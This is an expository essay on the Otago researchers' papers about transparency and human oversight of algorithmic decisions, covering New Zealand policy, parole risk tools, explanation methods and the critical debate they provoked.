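# The University of Otago research on algorithmic transparency and human oversight of automated decisions

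## The Otago researchers, their two papers and the basic terms

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan wrote two papers on automated decisions while they worked together at the University of Otago in Dunedin, New Zealand. The papers are about algorithmic decision tools, which are software that makes or advises on decisions about a person or a case, such as a prisoner's parole, a bank loan or an insurance claim. Governments worried about these tools tend to choose two safeguards, an explanation of the decision and a human who checks it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, contains versions of both. Each paper examines one of these safeguards.

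*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics hold machines to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers do not meet, perhaps because the critics overrate how transparent people can be. The paper concludes that a machine's decision should be explained by giving reasons, as people do with one another, rather than by describing the machine's inner architecture. *Philosophy & Technology* published the paper online on 5 September 2018 and in its 2019 volume, so citations give either year.

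The second paper, *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, came out in the journal *Minds and Machines* in December 2019. Its thesis is that a person who supervises a reliable machine tends to become complacent, over-reliant or too hesitant to overrule it. On this view, institutions should, with some exceptions, keep algorithmic tools out of high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task.

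Both papers rely on evidence of human weakness. The first defends automated systems on the grounds that people also explain their decisions badly, while the second uses such evidence to criticise human oversight, a popular way of making these systems safe.

### The project and the people

Gavaghan, a lawyer who specialises in medicine and new technology, began the work in January 2017 with Knott, a computer scientist who builds models of human language, and Maclaurin, a philosopher of science. The New Zealand Law Foundation, which funds legal research, gave them NZ$400,000 for a three-year study of artificial intelligence, law and public policy, as Corner reported in *Otago Uni gets $400k to study AI law and policy impacts* (2017). Zerilli joined as the project's postdoctoral fellow. According to the King's College London staff profile *John Zerilli*, he had spent three years as a lawyer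 before taking a doctorate in cognitive science and philosophy.

At the launch, Gavaghan said the "inscrutability" of some systems might make their decisions harder to challenge than a judge's or a police officer's. Twenty months later, the group's first paper cast doubt on that comparison.

Most of the early material came from criminal justice. The four organised roundtables on the subject in Oxford and Dunedin in November and December 2017. Their workshops at the time drew researchers such as Sam Corbett-Davies and William Isaac, who had published on bias in the software that courts and police forces use. This partly explains why the papers return repeatedly to parole and policing, although the authors mean their conclusions to apply to administrative decisions generally.

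Three of the four researchers have since left Otago. Knott left in 2022, according to Victoria University of Wellington, where he is now Professor in Artificial Intelligence. Gavaghan is Professor of Digital Futures at the University of Bristol, and Zerilli is Senior Lecturer in Digital Law at King's College London. Maclaurin remains at Otago as director of the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy, which the group founded in 2018. The University of Otago still lists Knott and Gavaghan on the centre's steering committee, alongside colleagues from law, politics, computer science and social work. The centre studies AI policies that other countries have proposed or adopted, evaluates the options for New Zealand and advises government ministries.

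### Advice to government

The centre grew out of a public row over a tool that profiled people who had overstayed their visas. New Zealand's immigration minister suspended it in April 2018, when it had been in development for 18 months and he had only just heard of it. On 19 April, Knott, Maclaurin and Zerilli published *Where did it algo wrong?* on the current-affairs site Pundit, calling for an agency to oversee predictive tools across the public sector. The agency would publish a complete list of the tools, with the inputs, outputs and learning technique of each. It would also report how often each tool's predictions were correct, whether it showed any sign of bias relating to particular social groups, whether it could explain its decisions, and how staff learned to use it.

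The government responded within two weeks. On 2 May, Clare Curran, the minister for government digital services, announced that she would formalise relations with the Otago researchers. Five days later, the University of Otago's *Otago experts welcome invitation to work with Government on AI framework* (2018) gave news of the centre. In October, officials published a stocktake, the *Algorithm Assessment Report*, which counted 32 algorithms in use at 14 agencies.

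The group published its fullest statement on policy, *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*, in May 2019. Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues (2019) start from existing law when they discuss explanation. Section 23 of the Official Information Act 1982 already gives New Zealanders a right to reasons for official decisions that affect them, so a tool that an agency uses must support explanations that those people can understand. If the tool's workings are too complex for that, the agency should add a separate system that produces explanations.

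They also recommend that the algorithms themselves be open to public inspection, whatever explanations the agency supplies, and that agencies build their tools in-house or buy them on terms that allow disclosure. These recommendations bear on how to read the transparency paper. It expresses doubt that describing an algorithm's inner workings gives the affected person a good explanation, but it does not conclude that agencies may keep those workings secret.

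Gavaghan and colleagues argue that individual rights will not provide enough oversight. People subject to a decision often lack the knowledge or money to contest it, and no single applicant can see how a tool treats a whole population. The report therefore proposes an independent regulator. Before adopting a new tool or putting an existing one to a new use, an agency would assess its accuracy, transparency, and effect on privacy and human rights, and send the results to the regulator. If the regulator found no new risk, or found that the agency was managing the risk adequately, the agency could go ahead. Otherwise the regulator could demand more information, attach conditions or, in rare cases, refuse permission. It would also keep a register of the tools in use and publish a report on them every year.

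In the same document, the researchers warned that a promise of human oversight may turn out to be a "regulatory placebo". They had written in the Pundit article that good training would keep case workers from slipping into "autopilot mode", but a year later they cited decades of research which found that experts are as prone to this as novices and that training largely fails to prevent it. They suggested instead that officials form their own view of a case before they look at the algorithm's output, and admitted that nobody yet knew whether this worked.

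David Parry, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, said in comments published by Scoop that the report understated the risks. He argued that only open, well-designed trials can establish whether a tool works well, not inspection or compliance with fixed rules, and that a regulator should require such trials, as a medicines agency does. His objection is fair, since most of the proposed procedure consists of agencies filing assessments of their own tools, although the authors also ask for continued monitoring once a tool is in use.

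New Zealand has since taken a different approach from the independent regulator proposed in 2019. The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a guidance page for public servants, gives that official the job of leading the "safe and trustworthy adoption" of AI across the public service. The same office therefore promotes the technology and writes the guidance on its responsible use. Government use of AI has also grown. The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* found 272 uses at 70 agencies in 2025, though its scope was broader than that of the 2018 stocktake.

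The four authors, with John Danaher, Joy Liddicoat and Merel Noorman, also wrote *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Press, February 2021) for general readers. Knott still works on the question. In *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI*, Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (2026) argue that existing laws on good government already enforce best practice in the design of AI systems, and that the main opportunity now is to streamline the scattered guidance that turns those laws into instructions.

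### The terms, in a parole decision

When a parole board decides whether to release a prisoner early, it considers how likely the prisoner is to offend again. New Zealand's board makes this decision itself, but it has long received reports that include a score from RoC*RoI, a tool that government psychologists developed in the mid-1990s. The name stands for the risk of re-conviction multiplied by the risk of re-imprisonment. The tool uses facts that the prisoner can no longer change, such as the seriousness of past offences and the time spent out of prison since the age of 13. Its designers used a statistical method called logistic regression to estimate a weight for each fact from the records of past offenders, and the tool converts the weighted total into a probability.

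Some tools are simple enough for anyone to read. Gavaghan and colleagues give a toy example that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend from two facts: whether the prisoner behaved well in prison and whether the original offence was violent. If the prisoner behaved badly, the tool predicts reoffending. If the prisoner behaved well, it predicts reoffending for a violent offence and no reoffending otherwise. A prisoner who disagrees with the result can see which answer produced it and dispute that answer. A programmer could write such a rule by hand, choosing every step.

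A deep network, the kind of software behind most recent advances in AI, has no such list of steps. It consists of many layers of simple units joined by links, each with a strength or "weight". Facts about the prisoner enter the first layer as numbers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives, according to the weights, and passes the result on, until the last layer produces a prediction. The weights start out random. In training, the program runs through past cases, compares each prediction with what actually happened, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the predictions become good. But nobody has written a rule, and engineers who inspect the network find only a very large set of weights. Gavaghan and colleagues distinguish the learning procedure, which engineers can specify in full, from the procedure the network ends up with, which they call impenetrable.

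A decision process is opaque when people cannot follow or state how it actually works. Transparency is the degree to which the people affected by a decision, or those who review it, can know its grounds. Hand-written software can be opaque. Zerilli and colleagues concede that even simple rules can combine to produce effects that nobody can untangle afterwards, and a company can make a readable formula opaque by keeping it a trade secret. Learned software is not always opaque either. The New Zealand parole score, for example, comes from a regression with a limited number of inputs. The first paper's argument matters most for the more powerful tools that might replace that score.

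Suppose a board used a deep network, and a prisoner it had refused asked why. Engineers could supply a post hoc explanation, which is an account of a decision that someone produces afterwards, without direct access to the process that caused it. One method is to train a second, much simpler model to imitate the network on cases similar to the prisoner's. The simple model might show that age at first offence weighed most heavily. Gavaghan and colleagues call this a "model-of-a-model". It can show the prisoner which facts made a difference, but it doesn't reveal the network's own computation, and its accuracy depends on how well it imitates the network. A board member who writes up reasons after a hearing may be in much the same position, because people are often mistaken about why they decided as they did. The case for holding people and algorithms to equal standards depends on how similar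 their explanations are in this respect.

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can correct, what a machine decides. In the parole case, this is the board member who reads the score together with the file, hears the prisoner, and may depart from the prediction. The member is there to catch the tool's mistakes and to weigh matters that its inputs leave out, such as a job offer or an illness. The arrangement also has a legal purpose. New Zealand public law generally requires officials who hold a statutory power to exercise it personally, so an official who approved an algorithm's advice without considering it could be acting unlawfully.

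It is often unclear how much checking "human oversight" involves. When the government praised human oversight in its 2018 stocktake, Zerilli asked in Scoop's *Stock-take of AI in government a great start* whether this meant vetting an algorithm's design, monitoring its use, or assessing every decision. Only the last would have a person check every prisoner's score for errors before it is used.

### Two meanings of "control problem"

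The researchers use "control problem" to mean the tendency of human supervisors to stop checking a machine that usually works. Many readers will know the phrase from writing about superintelligence (machines far more capable than people), where it means the problem of keeping such a machine from acting against human interests. Similar worries are older. *The Varieties of the Technological Control Problem* (2019), an essay on the phrase's several uses, illustrates one of them with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who commands a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. The essay connects the story with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that people may fail to specify what they want from an automaton.

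In the apprentice's case, the person in charge knows the machine is doing the wrong thing but cannot intervene, whereas the board member in the Otago papers can intervene at any moment but does not, because the score has been right so often before. This can happen even with a risk score in a spreadsheet, which has no aims of its own and no great intelligence, if the score is reliable enough that people stop reading the file.

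## Whether human decisions are more transparent than machine decisions

A prisoner who loses a parole hearing can ask the board for its reasons, and most people would take the answer as an account of how the board decided. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that it is one. Their case against a special standard for machines has three steps:

1. The processes that actually produce human decisions are about as hidden as those inside a deep network.
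2. How transparent a decision must be depends on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine makes it.
3. Anyone who wants a higher standard for machines therefore needs a special justification, and the usual ones fail.

The authors still want the law to guarantee a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. They dispute only its form, preferring explanations that give reasons to ones that describe mechanisms, a distinction they take from Daniel Dennett. For parole, social work and medical screening, they recommend certification together with continuing checks on performance, such as independent reviews and published reasons, whether a person or a machine decides. For web search rankings, certification alone may be enough.

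They also accept, as an exception, that stricter rules for machines "would probably be justified" if machines became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because there is little point in installing a tool that does no better than the official it replaces. The second paper makes this a threshold for high-stakes use. They do not extend the exception to transparency, since they know of nobody who has argued that machines could be more transparent than people. This dismisses the possibility too quickly, because the explanation methods they recommend work by querying the system, and an engineer can run one prisoner's case repeatedly, changing a single fact each time. A parole board can't be tested this way because its members would remember the first hearing.

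### The House of Lords report

The Otago researchers' main example of a double standard is *AI in the UK* (2018), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee accepted that full technical transparency, which would let experts see how a system has been put together, is sometimes impossible and often unhelpful. But it called such transparency "imperative" in certain safety-critical situations, and wanted regulators to have the power to require more transparent systems "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". It also thought it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It acknowledged that this might delay the deployment of deep networks.

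Zerilli and colleagues object that judges, doctors and lenders cannot meet this standard themselves. Under the committee's approach, a hospital might have to reject a network that finds more tumours in favour of a simpler program that finds fewer, while still accepting a few sentences of explanation from its doctors.

The committee had heard this objection from several witnesses, who said it was unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than human decision-making. A group from the University of Edinburgh suggested licensing critical systems based on standardised tests, regardless of how the systems worked. The committee treated explainability and technical transparency as separate approaches, so its demand for a full explanation was not necessarily a demand to see inside the network. The charge of a double standard applies more to its willingness to sacrifice accuracy than to its demand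 for explanations.

Medical ethicists are still divided on whether clinical AI must be explainable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications spanning six years, found no consensus and no trend towards one.

### The evidence about judges

Most of the evidence that people are opaque comes from the courts, where trained professionals try to be impartial and give their reasons in public. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 2018 review by McEwen, Eldridge and Caruso of research on prejudicial publicity, which is news coverage that turns people against a defendant. The reviewers thought the great majority of judges and jurors do their best to resist such coverage, but concluded that it affects both groups similarly. A judge who does not notice this influence will not mention it in the written reasons.

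Judges sometimes knowingly give a reason for a decision that is not their real one. In common-law systems, a judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents until something supports it. An appeal may not reveal this. In Australian cases cited by the Otago researchers, higher courts would overturn a judge's discretionary decision only on narrow grounds, and deferred to the trial judge on whether a witness was believable. The losing side often needs permission to appeal at all.

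The paper also cites findings from psychology and neuroscience that people give recent events too much weight, see correlations that do not exist, and can handle only three or four relationships at once. Even a sentencing judge who states how much each factor counted cannot observe how their brain arrived at those weights.

Not all of this concerns opacity. A limited memory makes people less accurate, and narrow rights of appeal protect candid judges as much as evasive ones. The research on publicity is more relevant, because it concerns influences that conscientious people fail to notice. It gives good grounds for thinking that stated reasons are sometimes incomplete, but it doesn't show how often, or whether the explanations attached to a network's decisions are more or less reliable. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, knew of no study that had compared the two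 kinds of explanation for predictive accuracy. The Otago researchers write early in their paper that AI meets the human standard "in some respects", but in the conclusion they call it false that human decisions are comparatively more transparent.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic bias

The authors argue that machine bias does not justify a special standard either. They call a bias intrinsic when it is part of a system's design, structure or rules of operation, including when an input has permanently changed these. A bias is extrinsic when it comes from inputs that leave the structure unchanged, so that correct information removes it. Their example of intrinsic bias is racial prejudice in people, which draws on fear and often persists despite evidence against it.

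The Otago researchers think bias in machines is mainly extrinsic. Face-recognition software trained mostly on white faces may reject an Asian applicant's passport photograph because it classes the eyes as closed, and developers can correct this by adding more varied faces. The researchers accept that machines can also have intrinsic biases, since the mostly white and male developers of AI may build their own assumptions into a design. They explicitly assume that this matters less than a lifetime of social conditioning does in a person.

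The distinction does not fit deep learning, because training changes the weights a network uses to make decisions. Training on arrest records that reflect prejudiced policing therefore builds bias into the network. That bias is intrinsic by the authors' definition, although they say it is not. Correcting the records afterwards does not remove the bias until someone retrains the network. Engineers can retrain a network from scratch, but nobody can do the same to a judge, so the authors may well be right that machine bias is easier to cure. But someone has to find the bias first, which is one reason to examine the network.

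### Committees, appeals and the photocopier study

Public decisions often involve more than one person. As Peters summarizes it, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's objection is that judicial norms and social checks may compensate for the limits of individual minds and so make human decisions more transparent and reliable than machine decisions.

Zerilli and colleagues had already answered a similar point from an anonymous reviewer. They replied that courts restrict appeals, and that publicity sways jurors as well as judges, even though a jury is a kind of committee. They accepted that committee members have to justify their views to one another, but argued that a justification often sways people regardless of its quality.

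They support this with an experiment at a photocopier, reported by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter in a New York university library approached 120 adults who were about to make copies and asked to use the machine first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. The table gives the share of people who agreed, with group sizes in brackets.

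| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (15) | 93% (15) | 94% (16) |
| Large | 24% (25) | 24% (25) | 42% (24) |

The empty reason worked for small favours but made no difference for large ones. Langer and colleagues inferred that people begin to attend to the content of a reason once agreeing takes some effort. Members of a parole board are surely more like people in that situation than like someone letting another person copy five pages first. The Otago authors concede that an informal encounter is unlike a high-level committee, but they omit the result for large favours, which counts against their use of the study.

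Even the result for small favours is fragile, because it rests on a difference of five people. Of the 15 people who heard the empty reason, 14 agreed, compared with 9 of the 15 who heard none. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), calculates that this gap of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14, and judges the experiment too noisy to be useful. Gelman also found a partial replication by Folkes from 1985, in which people at copying machines were evidently listening to the reason, since they were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt really sick. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one later writers cite them for.

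A better reply to Maclure from the Otago researchers is that the comparison is uneven. A group's decision may be more transparent than a machine's, but it is also more transparent than one person's, so the difference may come from having a group. This is a fair point about machines in general, but it helps less when an agency is choosing a particular tool. The alternative to a parole algorithm is a board with hearings and rules of procedure, not one person's intuition. The agency would have to build comparable checks around the algorithm before it could call it equal to the board.

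Outsiders can also explain decisions that the officials who made them cannot. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence in medicine* argues that people know much about the social norms behind human decisions, and can use that knowledge even when the decision-maker gives no reason. An observer who knows a court's habits may identify an injustice that no individual judge would admit to or even recognise. On this view, a network is harder to understand because the observer has no comparable background knowledge of it.

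### Reasons as commitments

Maclure still seems to treat individual people, without institutions around them, as no more transparent than machines. Peters disputes even this. He argues that when people give a reason for a decision, they also commit themselves to it. A recruiter who cites lack of experience when rejecting an applicant can expect complaints if they soon make a decision that contradicts that reason. The recruiter therefore has a motive to apply the stated rule from then on, even if it played no part in the original decision. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping.

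Peters finds support for it in experiments that other writers use to show how opaque people are. Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice the switch, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. When the researchers later offered the same pair again, these people kept choosing the face they had defended. In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues found a similar effect on political opinions when they gave people false feedback about how they had rated a policy. Many accepted the feedback, and their opinions were still changed a week later, especially if they had argued for their supposed view.

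A program that explains a network's decisions does not influence the network in this way. Peters imagines a network trained to predict reoffending from records in which age, ethnicity and criminal history are correlated. The network relies on ethnicity, but the explaining program attributes the prediction to age. Because of the correlation, the explanation still predicts many of the network's outputs correctly, and it will stay wrong until a programmer finds the error. An official who gave age as the reason, however, would tend to make age a real factor in later decisions.

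Committing to a stated reason does little for a prisoner whose case is already over because, as Peters admits, it cannot change the cause of a past decision. The experiments show people sticking to a choice they have defended, but the argument needs a parole board's reasons to govern its choices in new cases. Social pressure may also fail. If age and ethnicity are correlated, an official who decides by ethnicity but cites age can look quite consistent, and nobody will complain. Still, critics can hold an official to a stated reason, which supports Peters's modest conclusion that people are sometimes more transparent than machines.

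### How well people think they understand one another

Psychologists have since tested whether people overrate the transparency of human decisions, as Zerilli and colleagues suspected. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022) reports studies by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues. Online participants read about a human expert or an algorithm assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending, looking for disease in an MRI scan, or choosing whom to hire from a video interview. They rated how well they understood the process. In all three cases, those who read about the human expert gave higher ratings.

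Bonezzi and colleagues asked another group to explain how the expert or the algorithm would reach the decision before rating how well they understood it, which tends to make people more realistic about what they know. Ratings fell for both, but more for the human expert, and in some cases the gap disappeared. The researchers think that people project their own way of deciding onto other people. In line with this, participants who were told that non-experts could easily judge a defendant's risk claimed to understand the human expert better, but not the algorithm. Participants who thought about how they differed from a radiologist claimed to understand the radiologist less, but thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect.

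In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge report a similar illusion about doctors from five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants, and find that it contributes to people's reluctance to use medical AI. These results support the Otago researchers' guess about the source of the double standard. They do not establish that human and machine decisions are equally opaque, because participants rated their own understanding and nobody checked those ratings against how a judge or radiologist decides.

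A right to explanation could give people a false sense of understanding. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people who believe they could look up an explanation of an algorithm feel they understand it better, even if they never read the explanation. This can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds.

### Whether the stakes alone should set the standard

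Even if people and machines were equally opaque, there might still be reasons to require more transparency from machines. Zerilli and colleagues consider two besides the one about committees. The first is scale, since one algorithm may decide millions of cases. They reply that human decisions can also affect a whole country, as when a supreme court issues a ruling or a leader sends troops abroad. They add that a wider impact only raises the stakes, which calls for more transparency from anyone, human or machine. That seems right, and it implies, though they don't say so, that a tool that scores every prisoner in the country should meet a stricter standard than a single board member who hears a fraction of the cases.

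The other reason is accountability. Unlike machines, officials who make bad mistakes risk dismissal or disgrace. The authors answer that people need such threats because their motives can lead them astray, whereas machines have no motives. But the companies that sell these tools and the agencies that buy them do have motives. The authors themselves note that agencies often treat the purchase as routine and not needing a minister's approval. If nobody can tell why a tool failed, it is harder to decide whether the company or the agency should answer for it.

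Hill (2024) argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if human and AI decisions are equally opaque, it doesn't follow that they should be held to the same standards. Günther and Kasirzadeh had earlier defended a double standard on the basis of the kind of explanation algorithms need, whereas Hill's argument is about what the opacity might conceal. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly uniform and their failures familiar. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and serve different goals. Hill's extreme example is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose to do. The more ordinary worry is that AI will discriminate, and conceal it, in new ways, whereas human racism is predictable. Hill would be just as wary of a new kind of human being who was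 as changeable and unfamiliar as AI, so the stricter standard is not a prejudice against machines.

Hill answers a stronger argument than the Otago authors made. In Hill's reconstruction, opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, so the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The authors wrote that they were inclined to join those demanding greater transparency, and they left room for special justifications. They could accept unfamiliar errors as one of these, but they would then have to give up the principle that only the stakes matter, because two deciders considering the same parole case can differ in how likely they are to err in a way nobody expects.

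Hill does not supply the evidence needed to judge how far this applies to a given tool. One of the works Hill quotes on new forms of unfairness cites theorems showing that it is impossible to satisfy every definition of fairness at once. As the Otago authors had pointed out, those theorems also limit people who follow structured rules. A simple regression that has scored prisoners for decades may by now be more familiar than a newly appointed board member. Hill's objection applies more strongly to a deep network retrained every few months. Even there, an explanation for each prisoner may not be the best protection, since a plausible one could hide the problem, as in Peters's example of age and ethnicity. Tests on large numbers of varied cases, like those the Edinburgh group proposed to the Lords, would be more likely to expose it.

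## What kind of explanation an automated decision needs

If a board refuses parole because of a neural network's prediction, it could explain the decision to the prisoner with a list of the network's weights or with a few sentences about past convictions. Zerilli and colleagues prefer the sentences, and defend this choice with the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory about the levels at which people explain behaviour.

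### Dennett's three stances

According to Dennett, there are three stances we can take to explain or predict what a thing does. The physical stance applies physics and chemistry to what the thing is made of. The design stance considers how its parts work together, ignoring the physics. Small children take this stance when they operate a video recorder, since they know what the buttons do but not how the electronics work. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and explains its behaviour by its beliefs and desires.

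Zerilli and colleagues give the example of Mary, who stays at home on a Saturday night. The usual explanation would consist only of her beliefs (that she spent too much last week and has to save if she wants a home) and her desire to own one. A design-level explanation would have to list the states of her brain throughout the decision. Even if a neuroscientist could produce that list, it would be useless to a friend who wondered why she hadn't come out.

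The intentional stance also works on some machines. Dennett's favourite example, which Zerilli recounts in *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2022), is a chess computer. An opponent who assumes that the computer knows the rules and wants to win can rank its 20 or 30 legal moves and expect it to play one of the best four. Working out the move from the program's code would take far too long. On Dennett's account, the stance is justified whenever it makes prediction easier, so he does not have to settle whether the computer really has beliefs.

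### The argument from practical reason

The Otago researchers start from practical reason, the reasoning people use to decide what to do and to justify what they have done. Someone may spend months choosing a career and still explain the choice in a few sentences, usually by naming the factor that mattered most. The researchers think official decisions have the same form, whether they concern bail, fluoride in the town water or the reinstatement of an unfairly dismissed worker. The stakes may be higher and the law may require reasons, but officials still act on beliefs and aims, and nobody asks them to explain how their brains produced the decision. Algorithmic tools now make or inform the same decisions, so the researchers conclude that these tools should be explained by reasons too, rather than by a description of their inner workings.

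More detail can make an explanation worse. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of a particular alternative, and they expect to hear only the main causes. The researchers also cite the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which tell speakers to say only what is necessary and relevant. A page of network weights does not meet this standard because it gives people details that are neither necessary nor relevant to their question.

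This is a good argument against giving a prisoner the tool's weights, but a weaker one about what anyone may ask of a machine. People have never had to explain their decisions at the design level, partly because they can't, so the lack of such a demand doesn't show that these explanations would be useless. Other people also need to understand the tool, such as an engineer looking for a fault. The authors point out that an explanation can suit its intended audience and be "totally inadequate" for others.

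### Four explanations of one insurance decision

The Otago researchers borrow four styles of explanation from Reuben Binns and colleagues, who drew them in 2018 from technical research and from legal commentary on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In one example, an insurer uses a model to predict a driver's chance of having an accident, and the driver does not qualify for the cheapest price.

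| Style | What the driver learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How much each fact raised or lowered the predicted risk | Age and driving experience lowered it a lot, and keeping to the speed limit lowered it a little. Night trips raised it, and monthly mileage raised it slightly. |
| Demographic | How often similar people qualified | 31% of drivers in their thirties qualified, as did 26% of those who regularly drive at night. |
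| Case-based | What happened to a similar customer | Claire, aged 38, drove 850 miles a month and made a quarter of her trips at night. She had an accident the following year. |
| Sensitivity | What would have changed the result | The driver would have qualified with 10% or less of her driving at night, or with 700 miles or less a month. |

Zerilli and colleagues think the input-influence and sensitivity styles fit best. Both show how particular facts affected the decision, which is what the person subject to it most wants to know. They compare the input-influence style to a judge's sentencing remarks, which set out what counted for and against the offender.

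Their choice seems right. The percentages describe other drivers, and Claire's story doesn't show which of her habits mattered. A sensitivity explanation also gives the driver something to do, such as driving less at night. A prisoner cannot change past offences, but could still use such an explanation to find out whether a mistake in the record changed the decision. However, none of the four examples mentions a belief or a desire, and the authors claim only that the examples are analogous to the reasons people give.

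### A faulty sensor

The philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, regard the Otago paper as the strongest case against a double standard and raise two objections to it. The first concerns Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed on 29 October 2018 (they give the year as 2017), killing 189 people. The software that adjusted the angle of the aircraft's nose relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor malfunctioned and sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down.

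Described from the intentional stance, the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. Günther and Kasirzadeh find this explanation insufficient because many different designs could have produced the same false belief. Only a design-level explanation shows that a single broken part could bring down the aircraft and that engineers could have prevented this with a sturdier design.

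Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behaviour sometimes needs a design-level explanation too. If a neurological disorder makes a patient swear involuntarily, a doctor cites the disorder and not the patient's wishes. But scientists know too little about the brain to explain most human decisions this way, whereas they can often describe how a program works. Engineers can also change a program more easily than anyone can change a brain, which makes people more responsible for what programs do. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that machines should meet a higher standard by default, although other considerations, such as the loss of a valuable but opaque tool, may override that default.

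The example is convincing for accident investigations but less so for what an insurer owes a driver, because nobody who asks about the crash wants to know whether the software had good reasons to dive. Even for the crash, the intentional explanation is a useful first step, since it identifies the false belief that investigators then have to trace. Similarly, a prisoner who learns that five previous convictions raised the score can reply that there were only two. Someone who understands the system must then find out where the wrong number came from. The prisoner and the investigator need different explanations, and a rule that required only the prisoner's would leave the fault in place.

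### Features that nobody can put into words

The other objection is that some networks have no intentional explanation at all. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 inputs, each recording the colour of a pixel. Its hidden layers combine these inputs into new features, and one that strongly affects the answer might be

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where x₁ is the value of the first pixel, x₂ that of the second, and so on. Some combined features correspond to an edge or a patch of colour, but this one corresponds to nothing that people have a word for. An input-influence explanation would have to say that the feature counted in favour of a dog, and nobody could say what the network thereby "believed".

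A sensitivity explanation does not help anyone predict what the network will do either. Even if the network would have labelled one picture as a dog had the second pixel been blue, the same change might make no difference in the next picture. Dennett allows talk of beliefs only where it leads to successful predictions. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people have to fall back on design-level explanations for such networks.

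That fallback would not help the person affected. An engineer can write out the formula, but the dog's owner learns nothing from it if nobody understands what it represents. The objection also applies more to pictures, such as a patient's scan, than to records. The inputs to a parole or insurance model are already named facts, such as age or monthly mileage, and an explanation can describe their influence even if the network combines them in ways nobody can describe.

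### Whether a simplified explanation is true

Engineers often produce these explanations with a second, simpler program that imitates the network. In 2016 the inventors of one well-known method, LIME, applied it to a network that distinguished wolves from huskies, and found that the network was relying on snow in the background. Zerilli says this is enough to reject the network's reasoning, since snow is not a property of wolves.

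The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simplified explanations can misstate what the original model does. The program that produces the explanation calculates differently from the original and sometimes reaches a different answer, so the person affected may hear a reason that played no part in the decision. Rudin recommends instead using models that people can read directly, such as short decision trees, which are about as accurate as neural networks for many tasks. Many developers reply that networks are still clearly better at tasks like image recognition and translation, as Fleisher (2022) notes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*.

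Fleisher defends simplified explanations by comparing them to idealised models in science, which help people understand a subject even though they misrepresent it. The comparison shows that an explanation can be good enough without being complete or exact, depending on what it leaves out. A physicist calculating how a ball falls can often ignore air resistance, but an explanation of a parole score must mention ethnicity if the score depends on it.

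### Explanations that predict

In a 2022 paper written without the Otago group, Zerilli revises the position, arguing that an explanation is often good enough to assess whether a decision was justified if it meets two conditions. It must be brief, usually because it takes the form of beliefs and desires, and it must let people predict the system's behaviour on other cases with accuracy well above chance. The second condition is meant to check the first, because the stated factors should lead to the same result again if they really produced the decision.

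Zerilli illustrates this with a parole network that has 80 inputs. Suppose the explanation is that the network rates prisoners as high risk if they are older than 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, and rates everyone else as low risk. Anyone can then predict that it will rate an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 as low risk, and test the prediction by entering the case.

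Zerilli says the predictions should be at least as accurate as those based on the reasons human decision-makers give. But he admits that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully those reasons reflect people's real motives, so his standard has no numerical threshold.

His evidence that short explanations can predict the results of complicated tools is also weak. He says that two facts, age and number of previous convictions, were enough to predict the results of a commercial risk tool that uses 137 variables. But the study he cites, by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, found that a formula using those two facts predicted reoffending as accurately as the tool did. Two tools can be equally accurate and still disagree about many prisoners. The finding supports Rudin better, because it suggests that courts could have used the readable formula instead.

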